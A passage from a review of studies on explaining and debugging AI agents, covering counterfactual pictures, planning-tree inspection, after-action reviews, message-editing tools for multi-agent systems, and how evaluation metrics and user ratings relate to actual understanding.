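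The comparison groups also differed. Singh and colleagues compared showing generated pictures with showing none, so their result reflects everything the pictures provided. Gajcin and Dusparic removed only the alternative action and kept the rest. This is a much stricter test of whether the counterfactual part helps, so a smaller difference is unsurprising.

Participants may also have learned little that applies to other crashes, since each crash depends on where the other cars are and how fast they move. The explanation "the agent should have slowed down three steps earlier" may be true of one crash but useless for the next, when a faster car is coming up from behind. Such an explanation also reveals little about the policy. It identifies an action that would have prevented that crash, but not why the agent chose a different one or when it will make the same mistake again.

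Both kinds of test matter to a supervisor. Someone who investigates each failure with the software open needs explanations that are easy to read, and the coffee study suggests that pictures can meet that need, at least when the cause is a visible object. Stepping in before a crash requires knowledge that carries over to new situations, and the highway study found no sign that people gain it from seeing alternatives.

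### Answers that carry over to the next situation

An explanation can help with new situations when it states a fact that remains true. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested answers to "why not" questions with agents that behaved unexpectedly but didn't fail. Participants predicted actions and ranked priorities, so the results are only indirect evidence about diagnosing failures.

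The method trains an extra model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward, alongside the agent. For a source c, it learns

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′),

where r_c is the reward from that source alone, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state, s′. Suppose stepping on a blue square costs one point and γ is 0.5, the value used in the simpler of the two experiments. The influence of the blue square is then 1 for the action that steps onto it, 0.5 one step earlier and 0.25 one step before that. The absolute value means that the model measures how strongly a reward is felt nearby, whether it is good or bad.

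When a user asks why the agent didn't go down, the software simulates the agent's own path and the user's path, compares the influences along each, and fills in a template to answer. One such answer is that going down would take the agent near the dangerous blue obstacles, and that going up feels safer. This method requires a simulator or an accurate world model, and the researchers used a simulator.

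Because the influence predictors are separate from the agent, they could misrepresent it. Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked this by combining the predictors to guess the agent's next action. The guess was right 72% of the time in a simple grid game and 73% in Crafter. In the grid game, accuracy rose above 90% where the influences were strong.

In the grid game, 81 people predicted whether the agent would go up or down to reach its goal. The software decided which objects were dangerous only after each participant had made a first prediction, so that everyone was wrong and had something to correct. Participants then saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the right answer, and made two more predictions. Both were right for 86% of those who saw "why not" explanations, compared with 67% of those who saw the agent's average value for each path, 63% of those who saw a heat map of values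 and 55% of those who saw only the right answer. Only the difference between the "why not" group and the group without explanations was significant.

The "why not" answer named the dangerous objects, which stayed dangerous in later rounds. Participants could therefore reuse the answer, while highway participants could rarely reuse advice about a particular crash. The advantage may also have come from being told which objects were dangerous rather than from the comparison between two paths. A group that read only "The blue squares are dangerous" would have shown how much the comparison added.

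The Crafter experiment split 96 people into three groups of 32. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so nobody could rely on knowing Minecraft. Among people who received "why not" answers, 41% predicted correctly before the explanation and 72% afterward. Scores stayed at 28% for people who saw only the agent's numerical values and went from 38% to 34% for people who saw no explanation. People who received "why not" answers also made smaller errors when ranking the factors behind the agent's choices.

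Some of this gain probably came from participants reading the answer in the explanation rather than reasoning about the agent. A typical explanation listed the agent's priorities after collecting wood: building a table, then a stone pickaxe, then getting stones. Participants could then be asked what the agent would do next, and in the ranking task they had to put its priorities in order. The group that saw numbers had no comparable list, only values such as 6.99 for one forest and 5.59 for another. Even so, 9 of the 32 people who had the list made the wrong prediction.

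## Studies in which specialists probe an agent's plans or inputs

The experiments so far mostly gave lay participants a short task and scored their answers. Some researchers have instead let a few specialists examine an agent at length, looking for real flaws rather than planted ones. One clear example proves that a flaw exists, and watching the search shows where specialists look and where they get stuck. But such a study can't show how often specialists catch flaws, because nobody knows how many there were to find. It also can't show that they needed the tool, unless others search without it.

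### A planning agent whose predictions people can read

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied an agent that plays Tug of War, a strategy game their lab built with the StarCraft II engine. Each player has one base in a top lane and another in a bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, each player chooses a lane and buys buildings there. Each building then produces one fighting unit per round, which marches automatically toward the enemy base. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the owner of the weakest one loses.

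The DreamerV3 agent in the coffee experiment learned from imagined rollouts during training. The Tug of War agent produces them before every move, using three learned parts:

1. An action ranker scores the possible purchases and keeps the agent's 20 best and the opponent's 10 best.
2. A transition model predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later for each of the 200 combinations.
3. From each predicted state, the agent repeats both steps with five purchases of its own and three of the opponent's, which gives 3,000 predicted states one minute ahead (author's arithmetic).
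4. An evaluation function estimates the chance of winning from each of those states.

The agent then picks the purchase a with the highest value of

min_b max_a′ min_b′ V(T(T(s, a, b), a′, b′)),

where s is the current state, T is the transition model, V is the estimated chance of winning, a′ is the agent's next purchase, and b and b′ are the opponent's purchases. In other words, it assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that hurts it most. Suppose one purchase gives an 80% chance of winning against one reply and 40% against another, while a second purchase gives 65% and 60%. The agent makes the second purchase because its worst case is better.

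The branches of the tree that the agent doesn't follow are counterfactual outcomes predicted by its model. Each node displayed the buildings, the health of the bases, and the number of units of each type in each quarter of a lane. The estimated probabilities of the different ways the game could end appeared beside each action. At first the screen showed only the line of play that the agent rated best, and reviewers could open any other part of the tree as they needed it.

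The specialists could check whether the rules of the game allowed each predicted step. They didn't have to judge whether a purchase was wise, which is hard when the agent probably plays better than they do.

### What the agent's own builders found

Three developers of the system and two designers of the agent spent about four hours together reviewing 13 games that the agent had lost. They soon gave up on the opening rounds, where nearly every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. Instead, they looked at moments just before that estimate dropped sharply and moments when it varied a lot between purchases.

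They found several kinds of error:

- **Healing bases.** The model predicted that a nearly destroyed base would have more health a round later, although bases can't recover in this game.
- **Units from nowhere.** It predicted two enemy immortals, the most expensive unit, when the enemy had no building that could produce them.
- **Leaking lanes.** Two predictions in which both players bought only in the top lane had different numbers of marines in the bottom lane.
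- **Play after defeat.** On one branch the agent's base had roughly no health left, but the search continued for another round and gave the agent some chance of winning.
- **Flipped outcomes.** Two almost identical lines of play led to similar states, but the agent expected to destroy the top base in one and the bottom base in the other.

The team then wrote a script to search every tree from six lost games for healing bases. In four of the games, shortly before losing, the agent had predicted that a base would heal, sometimes by more than 10%.

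These errors are real, since each contradicts a rule of the game or basic consistency, but it's unclear whether they made the agent lose any games. The script didn't search any games that the agent won, so predictions of healing bases might be just as common in those. Lam and colleagues also didn't correct the predictions and check whether the agent would then have chosen differently. These five people had built the system, so they knew better than anyone what its predictions should look like. They might have found some of the same errors by running checks on the stored predictions without opening the interface.

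### Writing a rule that the predictions must obey

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) turned this kind of check into a general method. It adapted CHECKLIST, which tests language software with large sets of examples built from templates. For the game agent, a user writes a rule describing something that should never happen, and the software searches the stored trees for cases that break the rule.

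The healing-base flaw becomes a rule about two consecutive states. For the enemy's top base it reads

health after − health before > 5.

The software flags a prediction that the base's health will rise from 400 points to 450, but not one that it will rise from 400 to 403, because the rule allows a margin of five points. Full health is 2,000 points, so the margin filters out the tiny errors that any learned model makes. The software turns the rule into a database query, counts the violations at each decision point and highlights them in the tree.

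The agent's developers ran this rule on the 103,520 predicted transitions from one lost game with 29 decision points. It flagged 26,540 transitions, or about 26%. The same rule for the agent's own top base flagged 2,403, or about 2%. A rule about immortals without a building to produce them found 663 cases, 611 of them at the last decision point before the agent lost.

These counts measure how widespread an error is, but not how much harm it does. A rise of six points counts the same as a rise of 600, and many of the flagged predictions lie on branches that did not influence the agent's choice. The counts also depend on the rule's five-point margin. In an example from the paper, a version of the rule without this margin flags a predicted rise from 1,991 to 1,994, which would hardly affect any decision.

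Other rules test the agent on situations that never occurred. The software intervenes on the transition model's input by swapping the top and bottom lanes in both a stored state and the purchases, then runs the model again. The two lanes work identically, so if the original prediction had three marines in the top lane, the new one should have three in the bottom lane.

### Seven students and 126 rules

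To test whether outsiders could use the method, the researchers recruited seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the game or the agent. After a half-hour tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing as many rules as they could.

The participants wrote 126 rules. The researchers judged that 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described things that would usually, but not always, be wrong, and 16 rested on a misunderstanding. A typical rule among the 12 was that enemy base health should fall if the agent has banelings, an exploding unit, and the enemy has bought no buildings that produce immortals, which beat banelings. A violation of that rule is a reason to check for an error, but it doesn't prove there is one.

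Of the 110 usable rules, 61 concerned cause and effect, such as units appearing without a building. Another 22 tested symmetry, 20 checked that values stayed in range, and seven concerned quantities that can only increase or only decrease. About two-thirds of the rules were not based on the examples the students had received. The total overstates the variety of the rules, because one student wrote 41 of them, including a series that only swapped the player or the lane. Another student wrote 13 but covered 10 of the 15 topics that the researchers identified.

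The paper claims that participants found previously unknown flaws, but its evidence is weak. It reports how many rules were correct but not how many caught an error. The one violation it calls surprising is that the agent estimated it still had a chance of winning after its base had been destroyed. This closely resembles the "play after defeat" error the developers had described a year earlier. The study does show that people with some training can learn to write sensible tests for an unfamiliar agent in an afternoon.

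Both studies depend on states that people can read. *Beyond Value* explicitly excludes agents such as MuZero, which searches over latent states, because a user can't write a rule about base health if no number in the state represents it.

### Giving reviewers a procedure

People who explore a tree of thousands of predictions can easily get lost. According to AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022), reviewers' success varied widely when they could examine the agent however they liked. The researchers therefore borrowed the after-action review, a U.S. Army debriefing method in which a group discusses what should have happened, what did happen and why. Mai, Khanna and Dodge first tried a version for AI agents in a qualitative study. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues later reported that participants could use the review with the agent's predicted futures to prove some of the agent's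 predictions wrong.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, then tested the procedure with a control group. Their 65 participants knew strategy games but had never taken a class in AI or machine learning, so they were specialists in the agent's task but not in how the agent works. Everyone watched the Tug of War agent lose a game and examined part of its search tree at two decision points, for 10 to 40 minutes each. The tree contained ten known faults, five in the transition model and five in the evaluation function.

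The 33 people who followed the procedure wrote down what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, and they could label the problems they found. The other 32 moved around the tree freely and answered fewer questions. For each of the 10 faults, participants could earn one point for marking its location and one for describing it.

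| Measure | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the 20 points earned | 23% | 8% |
| Points earned relative to the number of reports | 18% | 12% |

The first two differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001 for each), and the third is borderline (p = 0.046). People who followed the procedure scored about three times as high on average as the others, with about 4.7 points compared with 1.6 (author's arithmetic). Their odds of finding any given fault were almost six times as high. Khanna and colleagues describe them as almost six times as likely to find it, but a ratio of odds exaggerates the ratio of probabilities.

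Some of the gain may come from extra work. The group with the procedure spent significantly longer on both decision points, and its members had to go systematically through each row they opened. The gain is still useful, but it is unclear whether the questions, the fixed order or the extra time produced it. Participants who labeled problems with concepts from the game or from AI tended to score higher, perhaps because the labels helped them recognize the same error elsewhere, or because better reviewers choose such labels.

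Most of the faults were also easier to see than the agent's original errors. All ten came from errors the agent had made, but pilot participants had rarely noticed the subtler ones, so the researchers exaggerated nine of them. In one case they showed 21 marines in a lane where there could have been at most four. None of the 32 people without the procedure found the one fault that was not exaggerated, a single missing marine in a lane where three predictions should have matched.

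Because both groups saw the same tree, the experiment tests the review procedure and not the explanation. It does give an idea of how much reviewers miss, which the two smaller studies could not. Even reviewers who were given a procedure earned less than a quarter of the points, although most of the faults were exaggerated and the display showed only the relevant parts of the tree.

### Editing a message and running the agents again

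Agents built on language models exchange messages in ordinary language, so a person can edit a message and see how the agents' behavior changes. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool for doing this. The researchers tested it on a team of five agents: one plans and gives instructions, one browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. The team had repeatedly failed to answer two research questions correctly. One was how many at-bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks had in the 1977 season, and the agents exchanged 71 messages before giving a wrong answer.

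AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before each message. When a user edits an old message, the tool restores the agents to that state, delivers the edited message and lets them continue. The user chooses the alternative and sees the counterfactual outcome by running the agents, rather than relying on a learned model to predict it. The restoration is only approximate. For example, the web agent returns to the same page and scroll position, but the tool can't restore everything happening inside the page or unsend an email.

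Six people experienced with language models first looked for errors in two failed runs. They used the full tool for one run and a version without resets or the overview of past edits for the other. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but participants described the errors equally well with both. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit, which left little time for resets to help.

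Another eight people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the team to the right answer. They made 24 edits. Fourteen of the edits added more specific instructions, such as telling the web agent to sort the table by walks and read the first row. The other 10 shortened an instruction or changed the plan. Two of the eight people got the right answer. Participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 on average.

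Many participants couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. A language model can respond differently to the same message, and the rest of a long conversation may affect its response more than the edited line does. One participant ended up writing an instruction in capital letters. Some edits failed because participants didn't know how the agents worked. For instance, they asked the web agent to visit three sites when it could handle only one step per instruction.

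Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning. Epperson and colleagues suggest that early edits have more influence on what follows. But an early reset also makes the agents redo more of the task, which gives them more chances to succeed by luck. Repeating the run with and without the edit would separate these explanations. If the edited version succeeded in six of ten runs and the original in none of ten, Fisher's exact test would give p of about 0.01. With three successes in five runs against none in five, p would be about 0.17 (author's arithmetic), so even a large effect takes a fair number of reruns to confirm.

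### Later tools for pausing, replaying and branching

In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) compared a debugger for programming agents with raw logs. The debugger can pause an agent before or after each step and lets the user edit prompts, tool calls and results. Twelve people took part, some using the debugger and the rest, a control group, reading the logs. The debugger group identified 60% of the bugs in two agent programs, compared with 17% in the control group, and reported much less frustration. The groups scored almost the same, 67% and 64%, on questions about what another agent had done.

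Editing probably doesn't explain the difference, because participants diagnosed the bugs from runs that had already failed. The debugger also arranged the log as a conversation, summarized each message and listed every change to the code, and any of these could have helped. The sample was also small. If six people in each group tried both bugs, roughly seven of 12 attempts succeeded in one group and two of 12 in the other, and Fisher's test gives p of about 0.09 (author's arithmetic).

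Other studies change the agent or the course of action rather than a message. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), three different agents continued part of a session that each of 16 people had recorded with a coding agent, while software imitated the person's replies. Participants predicted which agent would do best, then watched the three replays and ranked them before learning which agent had produced each one. This design can reveal when people misjudge an agent they use, but the ranking measures preference, and chance could strongly affect the results because each agent produced only one replay. *WhatIf* (2026) let five emergency planners rewind a simulated evacuation, try a different course of action and compare the results. Three of them had been interviewed for the study that shaped the tool, so they weren't neutral judges of it.

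The preregistered experiment in *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) shows people either one or several of the paths that a data-analysis agent could take, and measures their beliefs before and after. People who see several paths can learn how much the result varies by chance from run to run, which they can't learn from a single rerun with AGDebugger.

*DoVer* (2025) automates the editing. It notes that small manual changes often work but people can't make them at scale. Its software therefore chooses a minimal change, reruns the agents and measures their progress. This could make repeated reruns practical, but a person would still have to work out from the results why the agents failed.

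## What accuracy scores and user ratings reveal about understanding

Experiments with tasks that have right answers are slow to design and run, so researchers also score explanations with software, which requires no participants, or ask participants to rate them, which takes a few minutes. In the agent studies, neither method is a reliable substitute for measuring performance. Pictures with mostly false captions helped people find a flaw, while pictures with true captions did not. The people who understood an agent best were sometimes among the least satisfied.

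### Scores that need no participants

Besides validity, which checks whether the agent really takes the stated action, two common scores measure how much the state has changed. For a game frame s and its counterfactual s′, Huber and colleagues define

proximity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₁ / (255 · S)

sparsity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₀ / S,

where S is the number of color values in the frame, three for each pixel. The first formula adds up the sizes of all the changes, and 255 is the largest change that one color value can undergo. The second counts the values that changed at all. Both scores are 1 for an unaltered frame.

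Suppose a frame has 100 by 100 pixels, so S is 30,000. If an enemy covering 100 pixels disappears and each of its 300 color values shifts by 200, proximity is 0.992 and sparsity is 0.99. If every color value in the frame instead drops by 2, proximity is again 0.992 but sparsity is 0. A player would immediately notice the missing enemy but would probably never notice the darkening.

Every set of counterfactual images that Huber and colleagues tested had an average proximity between 0.992 and 0.998, so this score hardly separates good images from bad ones. Sparsity varied more. In Pacman, it was 0.45 to 0.73 for their method and about 0.33 for Olson's, which means Olson's method changed about two-thirds of the color values. But those values changed by only about three units out of 255 on average (author's arithmetic), so many of the changes were probably too small to see.

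The term "sparsity" can also be confusing, because some researchers use it for the number of changes, so a lower score is better. Gajcin and Dusparic report it this way for RACCER.

### How often the captions are true

Two teams measured validity in four games. Frozen Lake is a grid in which moves on icy squares sometimes fail.

| Method | Game | Validity | Requests that produced a valid counterfactual |
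|---|---|---|---|
| Olson's method | Space Invaders | 0.17–0.18 | 17–18% |
| Olson's method | Pacman | 0.20–0.28 | 20–28% |
| GANterfactual-RL | Space Invaders | 0.53–0.70 | 53–70% |
| GANterfactual-RL | Pacman | 0.46–0.59 | 46–59% |
| GANterfactual-RL | Dragon game | 0.58 | 58% |
| RACCER | Dragon game | 1.0 | 75% |
| GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake | 0.46 | 46% |
| RACCER | Frozen Lake | 1.0 | 81% |

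The figures for Olson's method are mostly close to chance. Space Invaders has six actions and Pacman has five, so if the agent's response to a picture had nothing to do with the requested action, the two would still match at a rate of about 0.17 or 0.20 (author's arithmetic). Only the blue-ghost agent in Pacman, at 0.28, did clearly better. Huber and colleagues took these measurements while promoting a rival method, but Olson co-authored their paper, so a careless test of his method is less likely.

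RACCER scores 1.0 because it discards every candidate that fails the check, and any method could do the same by showing fewer pictures. The last column therefore gives a fairer comparison. RACCER still leads there in the dragon game, but by 17 percentage points instead of 42. Its states also follow the rules of the game, while about a quarter of GANterfactual-RL's dragon-game states broke them, for instance by adding or removing trees in ways the researchers considered unrealistic.

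Both methods can do worse when the agent is only partly trained. Gajcin and Dusparic stopped training after a tenth of the usual time and repeated the test. In Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL's validity fell to 0.20, and RACCER found a counterfactual for only 43.5% of requests. The researchers had expected GANterfactual-RL to do poorly, because a half-trained agent acts partly at random, which makes it hard to tell apart the frames that go with each action. A developer looking for bugs is quite likely to be examining a partly trained agent.

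Validity can't be used to rank all three methods across games. Two of the methods were tested on Space Invaders and Pacman and two on the grid games, and a grid with a few objects is much easier to alter correctly than a picture of thousands of pixels.

### Why false captions helped and true ones did not

The real game frames in the Space Invaders experiment had perfect validity, because the agent had taken the stated action in each one, but they did not help people find the flawed agent. Olson's generated frames did help, even though fewer than one in five frames of this kind made the agent act as stated when Huber and colleagues tested the same agents.

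The two results are compatible because validity depends on whether all the changes in a frame together trigger one particular action, while the task only required participants to notice the ship that never moved. That clue remained when the captions were false but was missing from the real frames.

A score designed for this task would count how often each object moves in each agent's counterfactuals. The generated frames would have scored better on it, and no participants would have been needed. But to design it, someone would have had to guess that the flaw involved an ignored object, and a developer looking for an unknown flaw doesn't know that.

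Huber and colleagues point to the same clue. They observed that their own method also leaves the ship in place for the flawed agent, and they conclude that its pictures are similarly effective for finding the flaw. That is plausible, but their evidence doesn't establish it, because they didn't show those pictures to anyone in a Space Invaders experiment.

In Pacman, the group that saw the more valid pictures scored highest on naming the important objects. But even there, people who saw Olson's pictures, whose captions were mostly false, did no worse than people who saw no pictures.

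False captions should matter more when people have to learn how an object must change. If the caption under a picture of a distant ghost wrongly states that the agent would turn around, someone who remembers the example will predict the wrong action. Validity is therefore a sensible minimum requirement for teaching people to predict actions, but people may learn nothing even when validity is high.

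### Checking the story people tell about a picture

Even an accurate picture can lead people to a wrong explanation of the agent. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) found that researchers often used saliency maps of Atari agents to support subjective or unfalsifiable claims about the agents. They proposed testing each claim by turning it into a prediction, changing the game accordingly and checking whether the prediction held.

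Atrey and colleagues give an example from Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Once the ball has cut a tunnel through the wall, it can bounce around behind the bricks and score quickly. Saliency maps highlighted the area around the tunnel, which could suggest that the agent has learned to recognize tunnels and aim for them. The researchers then mirrored the scene to put the tunnel on the other side. An agent that recognizes tunnels should treat both scenes alike, but the saliency maps did not highlight the mirrored tunnel in the same way. The agent may have learned something about that part of the screen instead.

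They conclude that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The same test would work for counterfactual pictures. A participant who concludes from five Pacman frames that the agent fears ghosts could ask for a new situation in which a ghost approaches from another direction. If the agent ignores the ghost, the participant's account is wrong, even if the original five pictures had high validity.

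### Whether people like what the scores reward

Scores that don't track performance might still track what people regard as a good explanation. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, using automated classifications instead of agents. A model used tables of data to predict whether a mushroom was poisonous, which weight category a person belonged to, or whether a patient had heart disease. Software then generated counterfactuals, such as a mushroom with a different odor that the model would classify as edible.

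The 167 participants each rated 12 of the 85 counterfactuals on whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual got about 24 sets of ratings. The researchers averaged the five ratings into one and compared it with seven computed scores, including proximity and sparsity.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one of the seven scores correlated significantly with the average rating (r = 0.307). The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value. The exception, called the "trust score", measures relative distance rather than anyone's trust. It compares how far the changed example lies from known examples of another class with how far it lies from examples of its own predicted class.

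The pattern varied by dataset. For mushrooms, scores for the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For weight categories, most correlations were positive, and some reached 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, none was significant. Combining the scores didn't help much. The researchers trained models on all 127 possible combinations and tested them on explanations the models had not seen. Most predicted the ratings less well than guessing the average every time. In the example they describe in detail, the best combination of three scores accounted for about a third of the variation in satisfaction in the heart-disease task.

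These results show that the scores are poor general substitutes for ratings, but they don't establish what people prefer. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations. It also tested 126 correlations within the datasets, and about six would be significant by chance if no real relationships existed (author's arithmetic).

There is also some doubt about whether people preferred smaller or larger changes to the mushrooms. Liedeker and colleagues infer from the negative correlations that people preferred smaller ones. But the answer scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't state whether they reversed it before the analysis. If they didn't, the correlations would mean that people preferred larger changes.

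A smaller study of loan decisions suggests one reason for the mismatch. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people 20 rejected applications, each with two sets of changes that would have led to approval. People preferred the set closer to the original application (better proximity) about 64% of the time and the set that changed fewer features (better sparsity) about 69% of the time. Random guessing would match their preferences half the time.

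Their reasons differed. One participant would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than asked for a smaller loan, although the researchers had assumed that changing the loan was easier. Choudhury and colleagues then developed a model that gives each person their own weights and a limit on how much change they would accept. It predicted preferences with 84% accuracy in a further study of 41 participants.

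Both studies compare computed scores with users' opinions, not with their performance. The loan study is also a weak guide to explaining agents, because a loan applicant has to make the suggested changes, whereas a supervisor usually just wants to understand the agent. A picture with several changes could still suit a supervisor if it makes the agent's rule obvious.

### Ratings beside performance

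We can compare ratings with performance directly in the agent studies. In the table, "higher" and "lower" describe significant differences unless noted, and a dash means the study did not measure the quantity or did not report a result for this comparison.

| Study and comparison | Performance | Satisfaction | Trust | Confidence | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II: causal answers, compared with simpler or no answers | Higher | Reported as higher | No significant effect | – | – |
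| Pacman: new images, compared with none | Higher for strategy, no gain for choosing agents | Lower on the strategy task (author's arithmetic) | – | – | – |
| Highway preferences: outcome videos plus reward bars, compared with either alone | Higher | No significant difference | – | No significant difference | – |
| Dragon game: RACCER, compared with GANterfactual-RL | Slightly higher for prediction, no gain for choosing agents | – | No significant difference | – | – |
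| Highway crashes: alternative action shown, compared with not shown | No difference | Not quite significant | No significant difference | Higher | – |
| Coffee-making: generated pictures, compared with none | Higher | Higher | Higher | – | Lower |

Explanations raised ratings without improving performance only in the crash study. In the coffee study, both improved. In the Pacman study and the study of highway preferences, people performed better but were not more satisfied. Madumal and colleagues report that causal answers improved both performance and satisfaction in StarCraft II but had no significant effect on trust.

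These are group averages, so they can't show whether the most satisfied participants also understood the most. To find out, researchers would have to compare each participant's ratings with their accuracy score.

### People who understood more but liked it less

In the Pacman study, participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale after naming the important objects and again after choosing between agents. The control group's first rating averaged 3.77, compared with 3.20 for those who saw Olson's images (p = 0.004). The second ratings averaged 3.75 and 3.14 (p = 0.008).

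For their own images, Huber and colleagues report only that people were not more satisfied than the control group, which saw no counterfactuals. Their one-sided test looked only for higher satisfaction, and its p-value of 0.996 means that satisfaction was lower. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.008 (author's arithmetic), so the group that understood the agents best was significantly less satisfied than the control group. After the second task, it was again less satisfied, but the difference fell just short of significance.

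This may be partly because the groups were rating different things. The control group rated clean frames from a real game. Participants in both image groups complained about visual artifacts, and one person who saw the new images found them somewhat helpful but flawed. A low rating could therefore reflect the quality of the images rather than what the person learned from them. Huber and colleagues also suggest that the extra pictures took more effort to interpret, and note that earlier studies of saliency maps and reward bars found no significant effect on satisfaction.

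In both of their studies of driving agents, Amitai and colleagues asked participants to rate their satisfaction on a seven-point scale and their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale.

| Explanation | Correct | Satisfaction (1–7) | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary videos only | 31% | 5.40 | – |
| Outcome videos | 42%, 40% | 4.90, 5.16 | 4.04, 3.93 |
| Reward bars | 45%, 48% | 5.06, 5.06 | 3.80, 4.02 |
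| Outcome videos and reward bars | 64%, 63% | 5.29, 5.04 | 4.03, 3.83 |

Where a cell has two numbers, the first is from the first study and the second from the second.

The group that did worst had the highest average satisfaction, although the differences were not significant. Those participants watched only ordinary videos, so they had little to confuse them. In the second study, 28 of the 49 people ranked the outcome videos first, and 26 ranked the combined explanation last, though it was the most effective. One of those 26 wrote that "the combination is too confusing for me", while a participant who liked the combination found each explanation more confusing by itself.

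The confidence ratings are more worrying because people were about equally confident whether they got 42% or 64% of the answers right, averaging around 4 out of 5 in both cases. A supervisor who relied on their own confidence would not notice that the outcome videos alone had left them wrong more often than right.

### Trust in an agent that kept failing

The coffee study produced the most favorable set of ratings. People who saw the generated pictures gave better ratings for satisfaction (p about 0.004), trust (p about 0.034) and workload (p about 0.0001). The satisfaction comparison was reasonably fair, since each group rated its own "error report" and the reports differed only in the added pictures. The pictures also helped people find the causes of failures.

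The increase in trust is harder to interpret, because the agent failed or performed inefficiently in every video. Singh and colleagues had predicted higher trust in the agent. If that is what they measured, the explanations made people trust an unreliable agent more, which is the opposite of calibrated trust. But the only questionnaire statement they quote is "I am wary of the tool", and participants may have taken "the tool" to mean the error report, which would have been reasonable to trust more.

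A follow-up study could ask about the agent and the report separately, naming each one. It could also ask people to decide when to let the agent make coffee unsupervised. People with calibrated trust would let it work in the original kitchen, but not after someone had moved the stove.

The statistical evidence for the increase in trust is also fairly weak. Singh and colleagues used one-sided tests for at least some of their accuracy and time results. If the test for trust was also one-sided, a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07 (author's arithmetic), which would not be significant. Using two-sided tests would not change the conclusions about satisfaction and workload.

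Singh and colleagues measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with six questions about the demands of a task, and took the unweighted average of the responses. One question asks how successful people felt and another how frustrated they were. People who think they have solved a puzzle will tend to report more success and less frustration, so the lower workload score may partly reflect that these participants found more of the answers. It doesn't prove that the pictures were easy to interpret.

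The coffee study is the only one of the six in the table with a workload result. Huber and colleagues and Amitai and colleagues both suggest that people disliked useful explanations because they took mental effort, but neither group collected workload ratings, so they couldn't test this. The coffee result shows that more pictures don't always make a task feel harder, at least when each picture is beside the scene it explains.

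### Ratings that improved alone

In the highway crash study, people who learned which alternative action would have prevented each crash were no better at diagnosing or correcting new crashes. But they gave higher average ratings on every quality that Gajcin and Dusparic asked about.

| Rating | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.0085 |
| Confidence in understanding the agent | 0.0342 |
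| Useful | 0.0348 |
| Actionable | 0.0465 |
| Satisfying | 0.0502 |
| Reliable | 0.0747 |
| Trustworthy | 0.1115 |
| Complete | 0.2478 |

Gajcin and Dusparic reasonably warn that counterfactuals could give people false confidence in an agent, but the evidence for this is weak. The study tested eight ratings, so there was a fair chance of at least one significant result even if the explanations made no difference. A strict correction for eight tests requires a p-value below 0.00625, and none of the ratings meets it. A two-sided test for confidence alone would give a p-value of about 0.07 (author's arithmetic). The correction is harsh because the ratings are probably correlated, and the shift of all eight in the same direction is still some evidence of an effect.

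Some of the higher ratings may be accurate, because an explanation that says which action to change and what to do instead is more detailed and actionable than one that omits the alternative. Participants could notice this without learning anything that would help with the next crash. The confidence rating is different because it concerns their own understanding. But participants gave one overall confidence rating, not one for each answer, so the study can't show whether they were confident when they were wrong.

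The dragon-game study, by the same researchers, used nearly the same questions. People rated RACCER's counterfactuals as more useful for understanding the agent (p = 0.0057), more complete (p = 0.0095) and more detailed (p = 0.0190). Their ratings for how actionable, reliable and trustworthy the counterfactuals were were not significantly higher. Only the result for usefulness would remain significant after a strict correction for testing all seven qualities in the questionnaire.

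That rating is consistent with RACCER's small advantage in prediction, but not with the results for choosing between agents, where RACCER had no advantage. The other method's counterfactuals were often invalid, so even a mediocre alternative could have seemed useful by comparison.

### What studies outside agents add

Gajcin and Dusparic took their concern about false confidence from work on ordinary automated decisions. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations*, Celar and Byrne (2023) ran four experiments with 731 people. The AI system made decisions about either a familiar topic, drinking and driving, or an unfamiliar one, chemical safety. People judged counterfactual explanations to be more helpful than causal ones, but the counterfactuals did not make them better at predicting the system's decisions. The highway crash study had a similar result with far fewer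 participants.

In another of the experiments, however, participants made the decisions themselves instead of predicting the system's, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did. So whether the higher ratings matched performance depended on what people had to do with the explanation.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found more generally that people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they made decisions with an AI system's help. Amitai and colleagues cite this work to account for the low ranking of their most effective explanation.

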